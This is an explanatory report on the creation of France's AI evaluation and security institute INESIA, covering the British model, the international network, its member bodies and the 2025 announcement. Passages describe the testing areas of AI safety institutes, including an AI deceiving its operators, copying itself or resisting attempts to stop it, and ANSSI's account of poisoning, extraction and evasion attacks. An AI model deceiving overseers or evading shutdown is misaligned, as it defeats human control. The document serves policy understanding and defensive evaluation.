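# The founding of INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security

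## What is INESIA, and what do AI safety institutes do?

INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle) is France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. Clara Chappaz, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, announced it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the main sessions of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France and India co-chaired in Paris. Four existing public bodies run it as a joint programme, and two central government bodies steer it. It has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts, hire staff or hold a budget in its own name.

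The economy ministry wanted the new institute to give France a full role in the international network of AI safety institutes, according to *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), a summary of the ministry's announcement by Campus France, which promotes French higher education abroad. The oldest of these institutes, the British one, had been open for only fifteen months at the time and served as the model for the rest.

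### The British model

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced it on 26 October, as his science secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The institute took over the researchers of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that ministers had announced in April and spent four months building, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

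Ministers set out its work in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Besides testing, the institute was to do basic research on AI safety and to pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The tests were to cover four areas:

- misuse, for instance whether a model makes cybercrime or work on biological and chemical weapons easier for someone with bad intentions;
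- effects on society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of a system's safeguards when testers attack them;
- loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to stop it.

The institute tests models on behalf of the government and the public, not the companies that built them. Ministers argued that companies did most evaluations of the most advanced systems in-house, without a common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. They added that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

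The institute's weak point was access, because it had no power to demand a model. Leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems, but ministers wrote only that they would "seek" the same for the institute that succeeded it. At the launch the government spoke of testing new models before and after release, which depended on the companies' goodwill.

The institute is not a regulator either. Ministers said it would not decide regulation, declare any system "safe", or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. They gave a technical reason for some of this: an evaluation may miss the limits of what a model can do, and it may fail to show that a safeguard works, so a certificate would imply more assurance than the test provides. There was also a political reason, since British policy on AI regulation rested on a white paper and the institute's job was to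 supply evidence for any later rules. Because it examined models at developers' invitation, the institute would in any case have had trouble enforcing rules against them.

France differed on this point because the European Union already had a regulation on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. In the interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), published by the research institute Inria, its AI programme director, Fabien Le Voyer, said INESIA's major difference from the other institutes was its place within that regulation.

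### Legal form, staff and money

The US government announced its institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the institute began work in early 2024. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither was a free-standing body at the start of 2025, so INESIA's lack of legal personality is not especially unusual. Its structure is more unusual, because its work runs through four members and two steering bodies, while each of the other institutes has a single host.

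The American institute also lacked a secure legal basis. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a letter urging Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The same paper gives the best figures for the institutes' staff and budgets just before INESIA was founded. The more established institutes each employed about 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts. Annual budgets were around $10 million, though the United Kingdom's was far higher than the rest, at about £50 million ($65 million). For the United States, CSIS reported a request to Congress for an extra $47.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year, but Congress had not approved it, and the money was to fund AI research, standards and testing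 more generally as well as the institute. Some of these numbers come from private conversations with officials, and they are reliable for little more than orders of magnitude.

Some institutes also had more secure funding than others. The UK government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce, and it promised to maintain 2024–25 funding levels each year until the end of the decade if the institute could show a continuing need. The American institute had its budget request and voluntary agreements on access. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests.

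The French design can be compared with that of a typical AI safety institute, which has a few dozen specialists, a single host organisation and about $10 million a year. The British institute is an exception, with a much larger budget.

### From Bletchley to Seoul to San Francisco

According to TIME, the first two AI safety institutes, the British and the American, date from November 2023, and the network of institutes was announced in May 2024. Between those dates, Japan, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office joined the field, and the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne called for a French AI authority in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024). Accounts of INESIA sometimes confuse the institutes with their network. Indiplomacy (2025), for example, dated the network to the Bletchley summit of November 2023.

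The network began at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, where France joined three texts. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer Ministerial Statement.

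In the annex, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They commended work to create or expand public institutions, including AI safety institutes, and listed forms that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models and building evaluations jointly. The annex sets no deadline, specifies no funding, and does not require signatories to found anything.

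The other two texts are even less specific about what kind of body a country should have. In the Declaration, the leaders supported efforts to create or expand "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". The ministers planned to share good practice and evaluation data through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". A research programme inside an existing laboratory would have fitted either description.

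So France had no obligation to create an institute. Publicity at the time made the agreement sound a little stronger than its text. After the summit, a notice carried by UKTIN, a British telecoms innovation network, described the agreement as committing nations to work together to launch the international network. Even on that reading, the commitment was only to the network, and each country could choose whom to send. The French government later presented INESIA as in line with the priorities of the Seoul Declaration, which was a reasonable claim of political fit.

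The list of members changed slightly after Seoul. Kenya joined, while Germany and Italy, which had both signed, took part only through the European Union, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. That left ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

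The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting (2024), they agreed to work together on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and including countries at all stages of development. They also discussed a first joint experiment, in which experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, "closed-domain" hallucinations (false statements in tasks where the model should keep to a given source) and command of several languages. The experts found that small differences in method could affect the results. This modest finding is a fair argument for having a network, since two institutes that test the same model may otherwise disagree for reasons unrelated to the model.

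Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led another joint exercise, which covered several languages and cybersecurity. Indiplomacy reported that France supplied data for the cybersecurity part.

France attended the San Francisco meeting without an institute of its own. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) allowed for this by describing the founding members as safety institutes "and government mandated offices". Kenya and Australia had not said clearly whether they would set up an institute. CSIS pointed to a French testing programme that two public bodies, LNE and Inria, had announced in May 2024, and guessed that an official institute might follow at the Paris summit. France had been a member from the start, and INESIA gave it a named body to send, so LNE (2025) was imprecise when it wrote that France "joins" the network with the creation of INESIA.

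### The four members and the two steering bodies

LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, is the INESIA member whose usual work is closest to evaluation. By its own count, it had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. That total covers many kinds of AI, so it is evidence of long experience in testing but gives little indication of LNE's experience with the most advanced general-purpose models.

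In 2018, the state put Inria, the national research institute for computer science, in charge of coordinating the research side of the national AI strategy. In 2020, Inria launched RegalIA, a project that studies from the outside how the algorithms of large platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes' collaboration* names Inria as the UK's partner for research on AI safety.

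PEReN is the French state's centre of technical expertise on regulating digital platforms, and it is based at Bercy, the seat of the economy ministry. It had already collaborated with the RegalIA team. It is the only one of the four members created to help regulators understand what software does.

ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, was created in 2009. Unlike the British institute, it can give orders. According to the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* (2024), a law of August 2023 allows ANSSI to require the companies that run the internet's address system to filter domain names that attackers are using, and obliges software publishers to tell it about significant vulnerabilities in their products. These powers concern cyberattacks and do not entitle ANSSI to demand access to an AI model for testing.

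ANSSI had 666 staff at the end of 2023, more than twenty times as many as a typical safety institute. That comparison overstates France's capacity, because most of ANSSI's work has nothing to do with evaluating AI. The relevant figure would be the number of people INESIA's four members could spare for it.

The four organisations already had ties. Hermann (2023) noted in a presentation for ANSSI that the agency had a framework agreement with Inria dating from 2021, and Le Voyer said that Inria had been working with the other three on evaluation for more than a year before the launch. Some of that work appeared at the summit, where ANSSI presented the results of several months' work with French and foreign partners on AI and cybersecurity, according to its press release *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

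The SGDSN and the DGE steer INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works under the Prime Minister. It prepares the meetings of the Defence and National Security Council, plans for major crises, helps to control arms exports and runs Viginum, the service that detects foreign manipulation of online debate. The SGDSN is also the parent body of ANSSI, one of INESIA's members.

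The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the economy ministry's department for industry and business, had dealt with security questions before. Daviot (2022), a critic of French cybersecurity policy, complained that the economy minister had used the DGE to prepare a €700 million cybersecurity strategy without consultation. He said the strategy was mostly about industry and a step back from the interministerial strategy of 2015. This is one critic's hostile account, but he described a tension between the Prime Minister's services, which coordinate security policy, and the economy ministry, which funds industrial policy. Those two parts of government now steer INESIA together.

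## Why did France have no dedicated AI safety institute before 2025?

France had public bodies that could test AI systems long before 2025, but it had no team with the mandate and money to test the most advanced general-purpose models, which is the main work of an AI safety institute. A think tank called for such a team in January 2024, President Emmanuel Macron promised an evaluation centre in May, and the government announced INESIA in January 2025. That leaves mainly a delay of about a year to explain, and to a lesser extent the decision not to create a separate institution.

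### The first proposals

The think tank, Institut Montaigne, published its first paper on the subject in April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit. In the institute's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023), Milo Rignell argued that Europe would struggle to catch up with the United States and China in AI generally, and that its best chance of standing out was in safe and trustworthy AI. He compared AI to nuclear technology because both have peaceful and malicious uses. He warned that systems that learn from examples can suddenly behave differently in new surroundings.

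Rignell made ten recommendations, including a €100 million project to build safe general-purpose systems, two benchmarks to measure their performance and trustworthiness, and a compulsory safety module in AI courses that receive public money. He did not recommend a safety institute. He assumed that the AI Act would give France a national AI regulator, and he proposed that it run a trial of the audits the Act would require, set up a "sandbox" where companies could test their compliance without legal consequences, and create a database of AI failures.

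By January 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore had all announced institutes, and Institut Montaigne said in a second paper, also by Rignell, that France was now behind. Rignell reviewed what the country already had. LNE had a team of about fifteen people evaluating AI. ANSSI had a national centre for certifying the security of digital products, and the data protection authority, CNIL, was supporting three AI projects in its own sandbox. The state had also put nearly €100 million into a programme on trustworthy AI for safety-critical systems. Rignell complained that nobody coordinated these efforts, and that they did not cover large general-purpose models and lacked the staff and funds to do so.

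He proposed to fix this in two stages. The first was an AI evaluation centre, which the government could set up in the first half of 2024 without waiting for a law. It would have three tasks:

- test the most advanced models, using the access that governments had negotiated at Bletchley, and inform the French security services about risks to national security;
- coordinate French work on European and international technical standards, which companies would rely on to show that they complied with the AI Act;
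- help AI companies to manage risks and comply with the Act, and cover the cost of doing so.

In the second stage, Parliament would turn the centre into an independent authority that also supervised general-purpose AI systems. Rignell argued that governments have a motive to play down AI's risks and neglect evaluation because they want to lead in AI themselves. He therefore preferred an independent authority to an agency attached to the government, such as ANSSI. His model was nuclear safety, where France had a regulator with a budget of €68 million and a separate expert institute with €288 million. He admitted that the comparison was limited because AI had no similar industrial footprint in France.

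Institut Montaigne, the best-known French advocate of an AI authority, gave no total cost for the centre. It asked for at least ten full-time posts to support companies and another 40 to 50 for evaluation, which would have made the centre about twice the size of a typical safety institute at the end of 2024. It suggested LNE as the host, with support from researchers at Inria and other institutes, and said the aim was to bring scattered expertise together inside an existing structure rather than add another public body.

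The government can hardly have missed the idea. Rignell had consulted the national coordinator for AI, an official at the DGE, and Fabien Le Voyer of Inria, who would later explain INESIA to the public. (Being consulted does not mean agreeing, and the paper carries the usual disclaimer.)

In a related request on 17 January 2024, the CSNP, a parliamentary commission on digital affairs and the postal service, recommended an independent national authority in charge of AI (*Pour mieux encadrer l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2024, Recommendation 7). Its members had been discussing who should apply the AI Act in France, so they probably had a supervisor in mind more than a test laboratory. They had heard two options, either letting an existing independent authority coordinate the work or creating a new one. The main supporters of a new authority feared that CNIL would otherwise have too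 large a role in regulating AI. The dispute was partly over which authority would have that power, and a body that only tested models would not have settled it.

### The AI Commission on evaluation and extreme risks

In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of government-appointed experts, presented a plan for French AI policy with 25 recommendations, costing €27 billion over five years. Its report, *AI* (2024), states that today's AI "will not lead to the end of humanity". The experts divided the risks into imperfections (such as false answers and bias), malicious use, and systemic risks to society. They accepted that criminals were already using generative AI, but saw no sign that it would permanently favour attackers over defenders, or that it made physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did.

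The French Artificial Intelligence Commission offered thin evidence for the claim about weapons. It cited only one study, by RAND, on large-scale biological attacks, which cannot support a conclusion about chemical weapons. It also cited its opponents carelessly. It described the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but its footnote cites the open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments instead.

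Institut Montaigne had given a more worried account of the same technology two months earlier. Rignell pointed out that people were already connecting models to outside tools, including programming tools and remotely operated laboratories, and that the best models could break into practice computers on a hacking platform. On this view, comparing a model with an online search misses much of what the model can do once someone gives it tools.

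The French Artificial Intelligence Commission called an existential threat hypothetical and said it might never materialise, but still concluded that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. It wanted audits independent of the supplier. It also considered red teaming, in which independent testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, a very promising method that still lacked agreed standards.

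The experts advised against making a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", responsible for applying the whole AI Act. They thought this would make the French system less resilient and keep sector regulators from building their own skills. A medical regulator, for instance, has to understand AI in medical devices whether or not a central AI office exists. This objection does not cover a body like the British institute, which does not apply regulation. In the same passage, the experts asked for stronger shared evaluation capacity to support the various authorities, which is close to what France eventually set up.

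The experts allotted €15 million over five years to a public and private "evaluation ecosystem" for France and Europe. This was about 0.06% of the whole plan, and the yearly €3 million was roughly a third of what a typical safety institute spent. They allotted €300 million to a diplomatic initiative on global governance, including a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and harmonise audits. Their institutional ambitions were international, and they hoped to launch this organisation at the summit France was about to host.

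### The plan of May 2024

Macron took up evaluation two months later. On 21 May 2024 he received technology leaders and politicians at the Élysée Palace and told them that Paris would become the city of artificial intelligence, as Davies (2024), in *Macron announces new investments in tech*, reported. The plan for evaluation had four parts, which DirectIndustry's *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* sets out:

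- a new evaluation centre, which Macron wanted to be among the largest in the world;
- a branch of the European Commission's AI Office inside the centre, to provide technical expertise for the monitoring of models;
- links with the British and American safety institutes;
- an "AI Olympics", a competition to compare general-purpose systems, with LNE and Inria as organisers.

*France 2030* (2024), the French government's press release of 22 May, was a more modest official summary. It listed a programme on evaluating advanced AI and a "Grand challenge" on general-purpose AI, but did not mention a centre. It gave no separate budget for either item, although it put state investment in AI at nearly €2.5 billion and itemised €360 million for nine university clusters.

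LNE and Inria signed a framework agreement that week in the presence of Marina Ferrari, the secretary of state for digital affairs. According to LNE's *AI* (2024), they would run an "AI Evaluation" programme through an evaluation centre. They planned to research security risks and ways to measure general-purpose models, develop tests, offer test facilities to companies and public administrations, and hold a regular international evaluation campaign. Systems covered by the AI Act would have priority at the test facilities. The programme included much of what Institut Montaigne had wanted from its evaluation centre and had the host it had suggested. The main omissions were the coordination of standards and any explicit role for the security services.

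Stéphane Jourdain, who headed one of LNE's testing divisions, told DirectIndustry that LNE had evaluated AI since 2008 but would need new methods for generative AI and was still putting together a dedicated team. In every evaluation, LNE's staff define the task, collect test data and have people label it, run the system, and measure the results with metrics that they often have to devise themselves. They can do this without seeing the company's code. Jourdain's examples were mostly robots and specialised systems, such as machines that tell weeds from crops. The laboratory that LNE had opened on 14 May, at a cost of about €1.5 million, tests robots in projected surroundings.

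LNE also worked for clients, who chose what to test. Most wanted to know whether their product was effective, and since no law required a safety test, LNE could not insist on one. Its AI certificate, dating from 2021, covered how a company develops its systems. Jourdain said it did not imply that a system was effective, safe or ethical. At a safety institute, the government, rather than a client, decides which risks to look for. The agreement of May 2024 was, at least formally, a step towards this.

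Jourdain expected LNE and Inria to have set up the new structure by the summer, and he wanted to show progress at the Paris summit. France still had no institute when the international network met in November, though the future members of INESIA were already working together on evaluation. By January 2025, the centre Macron had described, with its own premises and a place among the world's largest, had not appeared under that name. Its two partners became members of INESIA instead. It is unclear whether the competition or the branch of the AI Office had got beyond the announcement by then. The links with foreign institutes were the easiest to deliver, since France already belonged to the network.

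Parliament's office for science and technology, OPECST, returned to AI in late November 2024, two months before INESIA was founded. *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) covers more than evaluation. According to its summary, the report compares the French AI strategy with nearly 20 others, analyses about ten projects for the global governance of AI, and makes 18 recommendations, five of them for the Paris summit. When the office examined the report, one speaker warned that the technology was developing without anyone mastering all its implications, according to the Assemblée nationale's minutes. By then the summit was the obvious occasion for any French announcement, and parliamentarians were treating it as such.

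### Explanations for the delay

The best-supported explanation is that France trusted its existing bodies. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission expressed this trust when it argued for sector regulators with shared technical support, although it was discussing the AI Act. The government then took the same approach by giving the evaluation programme to LNE and Inria. This trust explains well why France did not create a separate institution, but not why the existing bodies had to wait until May 2024 for a programme on general-purpose models, when LNE had been evaluating other kinds of AI for 16 years.

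French officials treated the EU's AI Act as a reason to build testing capacity at home. Macron presented his evaluation centre as part of the effort to apply the Act and wanted the EU's AI Office to open a branch in it. LNE likewise expected its methods to help companies and authorities meet the Act's requirements. One could argue that France had no need of its own testers because the AI Office would evaluate general-purpose models for all member states, but that explanation is an inference, and it seems to me to get the officials' reasoning backwards.

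There is more evidence for the explanation that France wanted to support its AI companies. *France's Macron wants to boost AI* (Corbet, 2023) reported that in June 2023 Macron called for "smart" rules that would not hold back technology companies, though he also complained that Europe was regulating too slowly. France's position on the AI Act also seems to have changed that year. In April, Institut Montaigne credited France with bringing general-purpose models into the draft regulation. In late November, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for a code of conduct. CSNP summarized the official position as regulating uses of AI rather than the models, to avoid harming innovation. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, raised $113 million in spring 2023 and $415 million that December. These facts may be connected, but CSNP did not link them.

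All of these statements are about regulation, and it is only an observer's inference that they also apply to a safety institute. The inference is somewhat plausible, because British testers examine the model itself, before anyone knows all its uses, and a government that wanted to leave models alone might not like that. But an institute without regulatory powers places little burden on companies, and a French one could even help them. Institut Montaigne wanted its centre to pay for their compliance with the Act, and the AI Commission thought that certification could give them a competitive advantage.

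The government's own experts also expressed doubt about catastrophic risk. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission observed that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the British summit in 2023, and that France had put more emphasis there on the benefits of AI. It is plausible, though again an inference, that this doubt slowed the creation of an institute. The British government built its institute around dangers from the most advanced models, and a government that considers the worst of those dangers hypothetical has less reason to hurry. The doubt cannot have been decisive, since the same experts wanted France to evaluate those models.

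Tight budgets are the weakest of the five explanations, and this one is also an inference. France was short of money in 2024, but the sums involved were tiny compared with the €2.5 billion the government was advertising for AI, so if evaluation received little, it was because the government had other priorities.

Political instability may also have delayed the institute. Macron dissolved the National Assembly on 9 June 2024, less than three weeks after his speech at the Élysée, and France had three prime ministers between then and the end of the year. A programme that needed several ministries and public bodies to agree could easily have lost six months as a result. This is a guess based on the timing, but it fits the missed summer deadline better than any of the policy explanations.

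France can therefore fairly be called reluctant about some related ideas, such as a single authority for the AI Act or strict rules for models. The description fits 2023 better than 2024, because for most of 2023 there was little sign of a French plan to test the most advanced models. By May 2024, the President had publicly committed to an evaluation centre and two public bodies had signed an agreement to run it. France was slower than the United Kingdom and the United States, but not slower than Kenya or Australia, whose plans for an institute were still unclear in November 2024.

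## What did the government announce on 31 January 2025, and why then?

Clara Chappaz launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, six days before the events around the AI Action Summit began. Over the next two weeks, the government and the member bodies described the institute's purpose and partners in some detail, but did not give a budget or staff numbers or name a director. The summit is the most likely reason for the date, although the evidence is circumstantial.

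### The announcement and its date

Chappaz said the institute would help people understand AI models and use them with confidence. LNE and Inria, both members of the institute, date the launch to 31 January. Neither names a venue or a second speaker. LNE wrote that Chappaz "inaugurated" the institute, but did not mention a building.

The economy ministry gave its reasons in a press release quoted by Campus France. It said the government wanted AI to transform the economy, including sensitive sectors such as medicine, education, industry and information. This required tools to guarantee that AI was secure, so support for innovation had to "go hand in hand with anticipation of the possible risks". The ministry also mentioned national security and the Seoul Declaration.

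In 2023, British ministers had based their case on the dangers of the most advanced models and the fact that the companies building them did most of the testing. The French ministry argued that the spread of AI through the economy would go better if people trusted the technology. On that argument, an unreliable medical system is as much of a problem as a dangerous chatbot, because either could put people off AI.

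Some accounts give a later date. AEGE's *Bulletin de veille cyber* (2025), a news digest from the alumni network of a French business school, put the launch on 3 February, and the trade publication ActuIA put it in February. Campus France wrote on 10 February that the announcement came just as the summit week opened, which would make it 6 February. The dates probably differ because 31 January was a Friday, so much of the coverage appeared the following Monday or during the summit week. The government wrote on 6 February that it had launched INESIA in January.

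### Missions, steering and money

The SGDSN and the DGE steer the institute, and ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN do the work. LNE listed three missions:

- evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models;
- securing advanced models;
- supporting regulation.

*Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the press kit of the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, gives a slightly different list. It includes evaluation and regulation, but lists analysing systemic risks to national security instead of securing advanced models. Securing a model means making it harder to attack or misuse, while analysing systemic risks means studying what AI could do to the country, whether or not anyone can fix the model. Fabien Le Voyer of Inria gave a third version, which began with a research programme that Inria would lead, followed by support for the regulator and evaluation,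 and had no separate heading for security.

This may only be loose wording, and each body had an interest in stressing its own part. Still, all three lists include evaluation and support for regulation, but they differ on security. The partners seem to have had a clearer idea of the testing they would do for regulators than of their work on national security. They published no division of labour, apart from Inria's lead on research. ANSSI would presumably deal with attacks and LNE with measurement, since they already did that work.

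LNE's only statement about funding was that INESIA had the support of France 2030, the state's five-year, €54 billion investment plan. Neither LNE nor the government said how much of this would go to INESIA. Elsewhere in its press kit, the government gave the cost of a project to build a medical language model with 20 hospitals (€6.9 million) and the number of experts at the defence ministry's AI agency, which was less than a year old (115). It gave no budget or staff number for INESIA, and did not say how much computing power the institute would have or how many models it would test.

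In autumn 2026, the French scientific news service LaLIST reported in *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) that Inria was starting a €13.5 million research programme on the security and reliability of AI systems under France 2030. LaLIST did not mention INESIA, but this is probably the research programme Le Voyer described at the launch, since the subject and lead organisation match. If so, the money funds part of INESIA's work, and the programme started about 20 months after the announcement.

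Because INESIA has no legal personality, its researchers remain employees of the four members, which decide how much of their time to lend. INESIA cannot receive a France 2030 grant, so any such grant has to go to one of the members or to another public body. An AI company that wanted to share a model in confidence would likewise have to sign an agreement with a member or with the state.

Accountability is divided in the same way. ANSSI answers to the SGDSN and through it to the Prime Minister, while Inria and LNE have their own management and budgets. To find out what INESIA had spent, a member of parliament would have to collect figures from several bodies and decide which of their projects counted as INESIA's.

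A public body can operate without legal personality, as ANSSI does. A decree of July 2009 created ANSSI as a service within the state, and it has its own staff and a head, Vincent Strubel, who speaks for it in public. When LNE, Inria and the government described INESIA's launch, they mentioned no founding decree, dedicated staff or head.

### Work for the AI Act

In Le Voyer's view, INESIA's place within the AI Act set it apart from the other institutes. This also widened its subject beyond security. He told Inria's interviewer that its research would cover all the systems the Act regulates, "not just generative or advanced systems", and referred in particular to Articles 8 to 15.

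Those articles contain the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps to control a medical device. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The systems must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act does not define that level numerically.

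INESIA was to supply metrics, methods and test protocols for evaluating AI systems, and to create benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) where none existed, for instance in French. If a hospital buys a system that reads scans, for example, somebody has to decide which errors count, which patients to test it on, and how much its results may worsen when the hospital changes its scanner. Until those questions are answered, a regulator can do little more than read the provider's paperwork.

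This is very different from the British institute's main work. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones. National authorities mostly supervise the other systems, so when INESIA helps a French regulator, it will usually be dealing with a specialised system in a hospital, a school or a factory. Its work on the most advanced models has to rest mainly on its other purposes, national security and cooperation with foreign institutes.

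The division helps explain why INESIA's brief reads like two jobs, though Le Voyer did not put it like that. It also makes the choice of members look more sensible. LNE's long record of testing language, image and robotics systems prepares it very well for work on Articles 8 to 15, but only modestly for examining the most advanced models.

### "Evaluation" and "security"

The French government left the usual English label, "AI safety institute", out of the name and put "evaluation" first. It does not seem to have explained this choice publicly. "Evaluation" suits the institute's remit, since one can evaluate a system for accuracy as well as for danger. LNE and Inria had also already called their 2024 programme "AI Evaluation".

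"Security" is harder to interpret, because the French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. Road safety, for instance, is *sécurité routière*. French also has *sûreté*, which engineers use for a machine's safe and dependable operation, but usage is inconsistent. The French summary of the International AI Safety Report, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), uses both "sécurité de l'IA avancée" and "sûreté de l'IA avancée" on its first page. Campus France translated INESIA's name with "security" in one paragraph and "safety" in another.

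It is therefore hard to tell from the name whether the government wanted to move away from "AI safety". *Sécurité* also covers cybersecurity and national security, which would have suited ANSSI and the SGDSN, but it is only a guess that this influenced the choice.

On 14 February 2025, two weeks after Chappaz's announcement, the British government renamed its own body the AI Security Institute. This made the two names look alike in English, though much of the resemblance comes from translation. France could not have copied the name from the British announcement, which came later. The British government also narrowed its institute's focus. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, whereas INESIA had just announced a broad remit that included the reliability of ordinary systems.

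### The timetable around the summit

Several other events fell close to the launch:

- **29 January:** the International AI Safety Report appears. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel.
- **31 January:** Chappaz announces INESIA.
- **2 February:** the first duties under the AI Act begin to apply.
- **6 February:** the summit week opens, and the government publishes the press kit of its interministerial AI committee.
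- **7 February:** ANSSI presents a report on AI and cyber risk at the summit's scientific days.
- **10 and 11 February:** the main sessions of the summit take place.

The government had known for some time when it would need announcements ready for the summit. Bruno Bonnell, the official in charge of France 2030, and Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, gave the dates of the main sessions in a press release of 12 December 2024. The release also presented 35 projects selected with the summit in mind, so at least one other part of the government was timing its announcements to the event.

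The most direct evidence linking INESIA itself to the summit comes from Campus France, which wrote that the institute "has been set up in this promising context", meaning the summit week. But Campus France is a promotional agency describing the setting, so this is weak evidence of how ministers chose the date. Le Voyer discussed INESIA in an interview about the summit and listed its contributions to the event, which shows that Inria connected the two. In the passages Campus France quoted, the economy ministry gave the Seoul Declaration and the network of institutes as its reasons, which would have applied equally well six months earlier or later.

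The rest is inference, but fairly strong. France was about to host a summit in the series that had produced the safety institutes, and it belonged to their network without having an institute of its own. LNE had said in 2024 that it hoped to show progress on evaluation in Paris. Launching INESIA ten days before the main sessions meant that France had an institute when its guests arrived, and gave the institute a day of news coverage before attention moved to the summit. The partners may also have finished negotiating that week by coincidence, though negotiations often finish because of a deadline.

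The other dates explain the timing less well. The rules that took effect on 2 February banned certain practices, such as social scoring, and required organisations to give their staff adequate knowledge of AI. Regulators did not need INESIA's test methods for either. The part of the Act that Le Voyer emphasised was not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest. The government may still have liked the coincidence with the Act's first measures, which AEGE reported alongside the launch.

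The International AI Safety Report was also timed for the Paris summit, so a shared deadline would explain why it came out so close to the launch. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also caused a stir in late January with a powerful and cheap model, and Prime Minister François Bayrou opened the press kit with it. But he used it to argue for European investment, and INESIA's four members had already been working together for more than a year.

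### Joint testing and INESIA at the summit

Before France had an institute, it supplied cybersecurity data for the joint testing exercise that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led. This was presumably the network's second exercise, since the first was the pilot that members discussed in San Francisco, and the European Commission called one published in July 2025 the third in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

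Le Voyer said in the interview that in such exercises the institutes apply the same benchmarks to a set of models and interpret the results together, which helps with questions such as bias, where the answer may depend on the evaluator's culture. Supplying datasets is a useful but limited role, and it did not require a national institute. The exercise is therefore evidence that France could take part in the network's technical work before INESIA was founded, but we can learn little from it about what INESIA added.

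At the summit, INESIA came under trust, one of five themes. Le Voyer credited Inria with two contributions "through" INESIA. One was a public ranking of language models by performance in French, which Inria was preparing with LNE, the computing agency GENCI, the company Hugging Face and the government's AI coordination team. One of its benchmarks used questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. The ranking would help a French company or ministry choose a model, but it would give almost no information about whether the model was dangerous.

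The other contribution was to ANSSI's report on cyber risk, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025). All four members of INESIA (ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN) worked on it, along with the data protection authority CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency. Nineteen foreign partners signed the English version.

ANSSI summarised the findings in its press release of 12 February. An AI system is still software, and the most credible attacks on it are the usual ones, such as taking over a user's account or exploiting a flaw in a component. There are also three kinds of attack specific to AI:

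- **Poisoning:** the attacker alters the training data or the model. A camera system might learn, for example, to treat anyone wearing a certain colour as harmless. ANSSI thought that this particular attack would be very difficult to carry out.
- **Extraction:** the attacker recovers confidential data from the system, such as a vaccine formula from a drug company's model.
- **Evasion:** the attacker changes the input so that the system misjudges it, as when a fraudster adjusts a bank transfer until it no longer looks like fraud.

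ANSSI added that the cause of an AI system's error is unusually hard to find. After a suspected attack, investigators may not know for a long time whether the system can be trusted again, so an organisation should design its network to keep working without it. On 11 February, ANSSI and Campus Cyber, a cybersecurity industry centre, ran an exercise in which about 250 specialists practised for an attack on an AI system and its suppliers.

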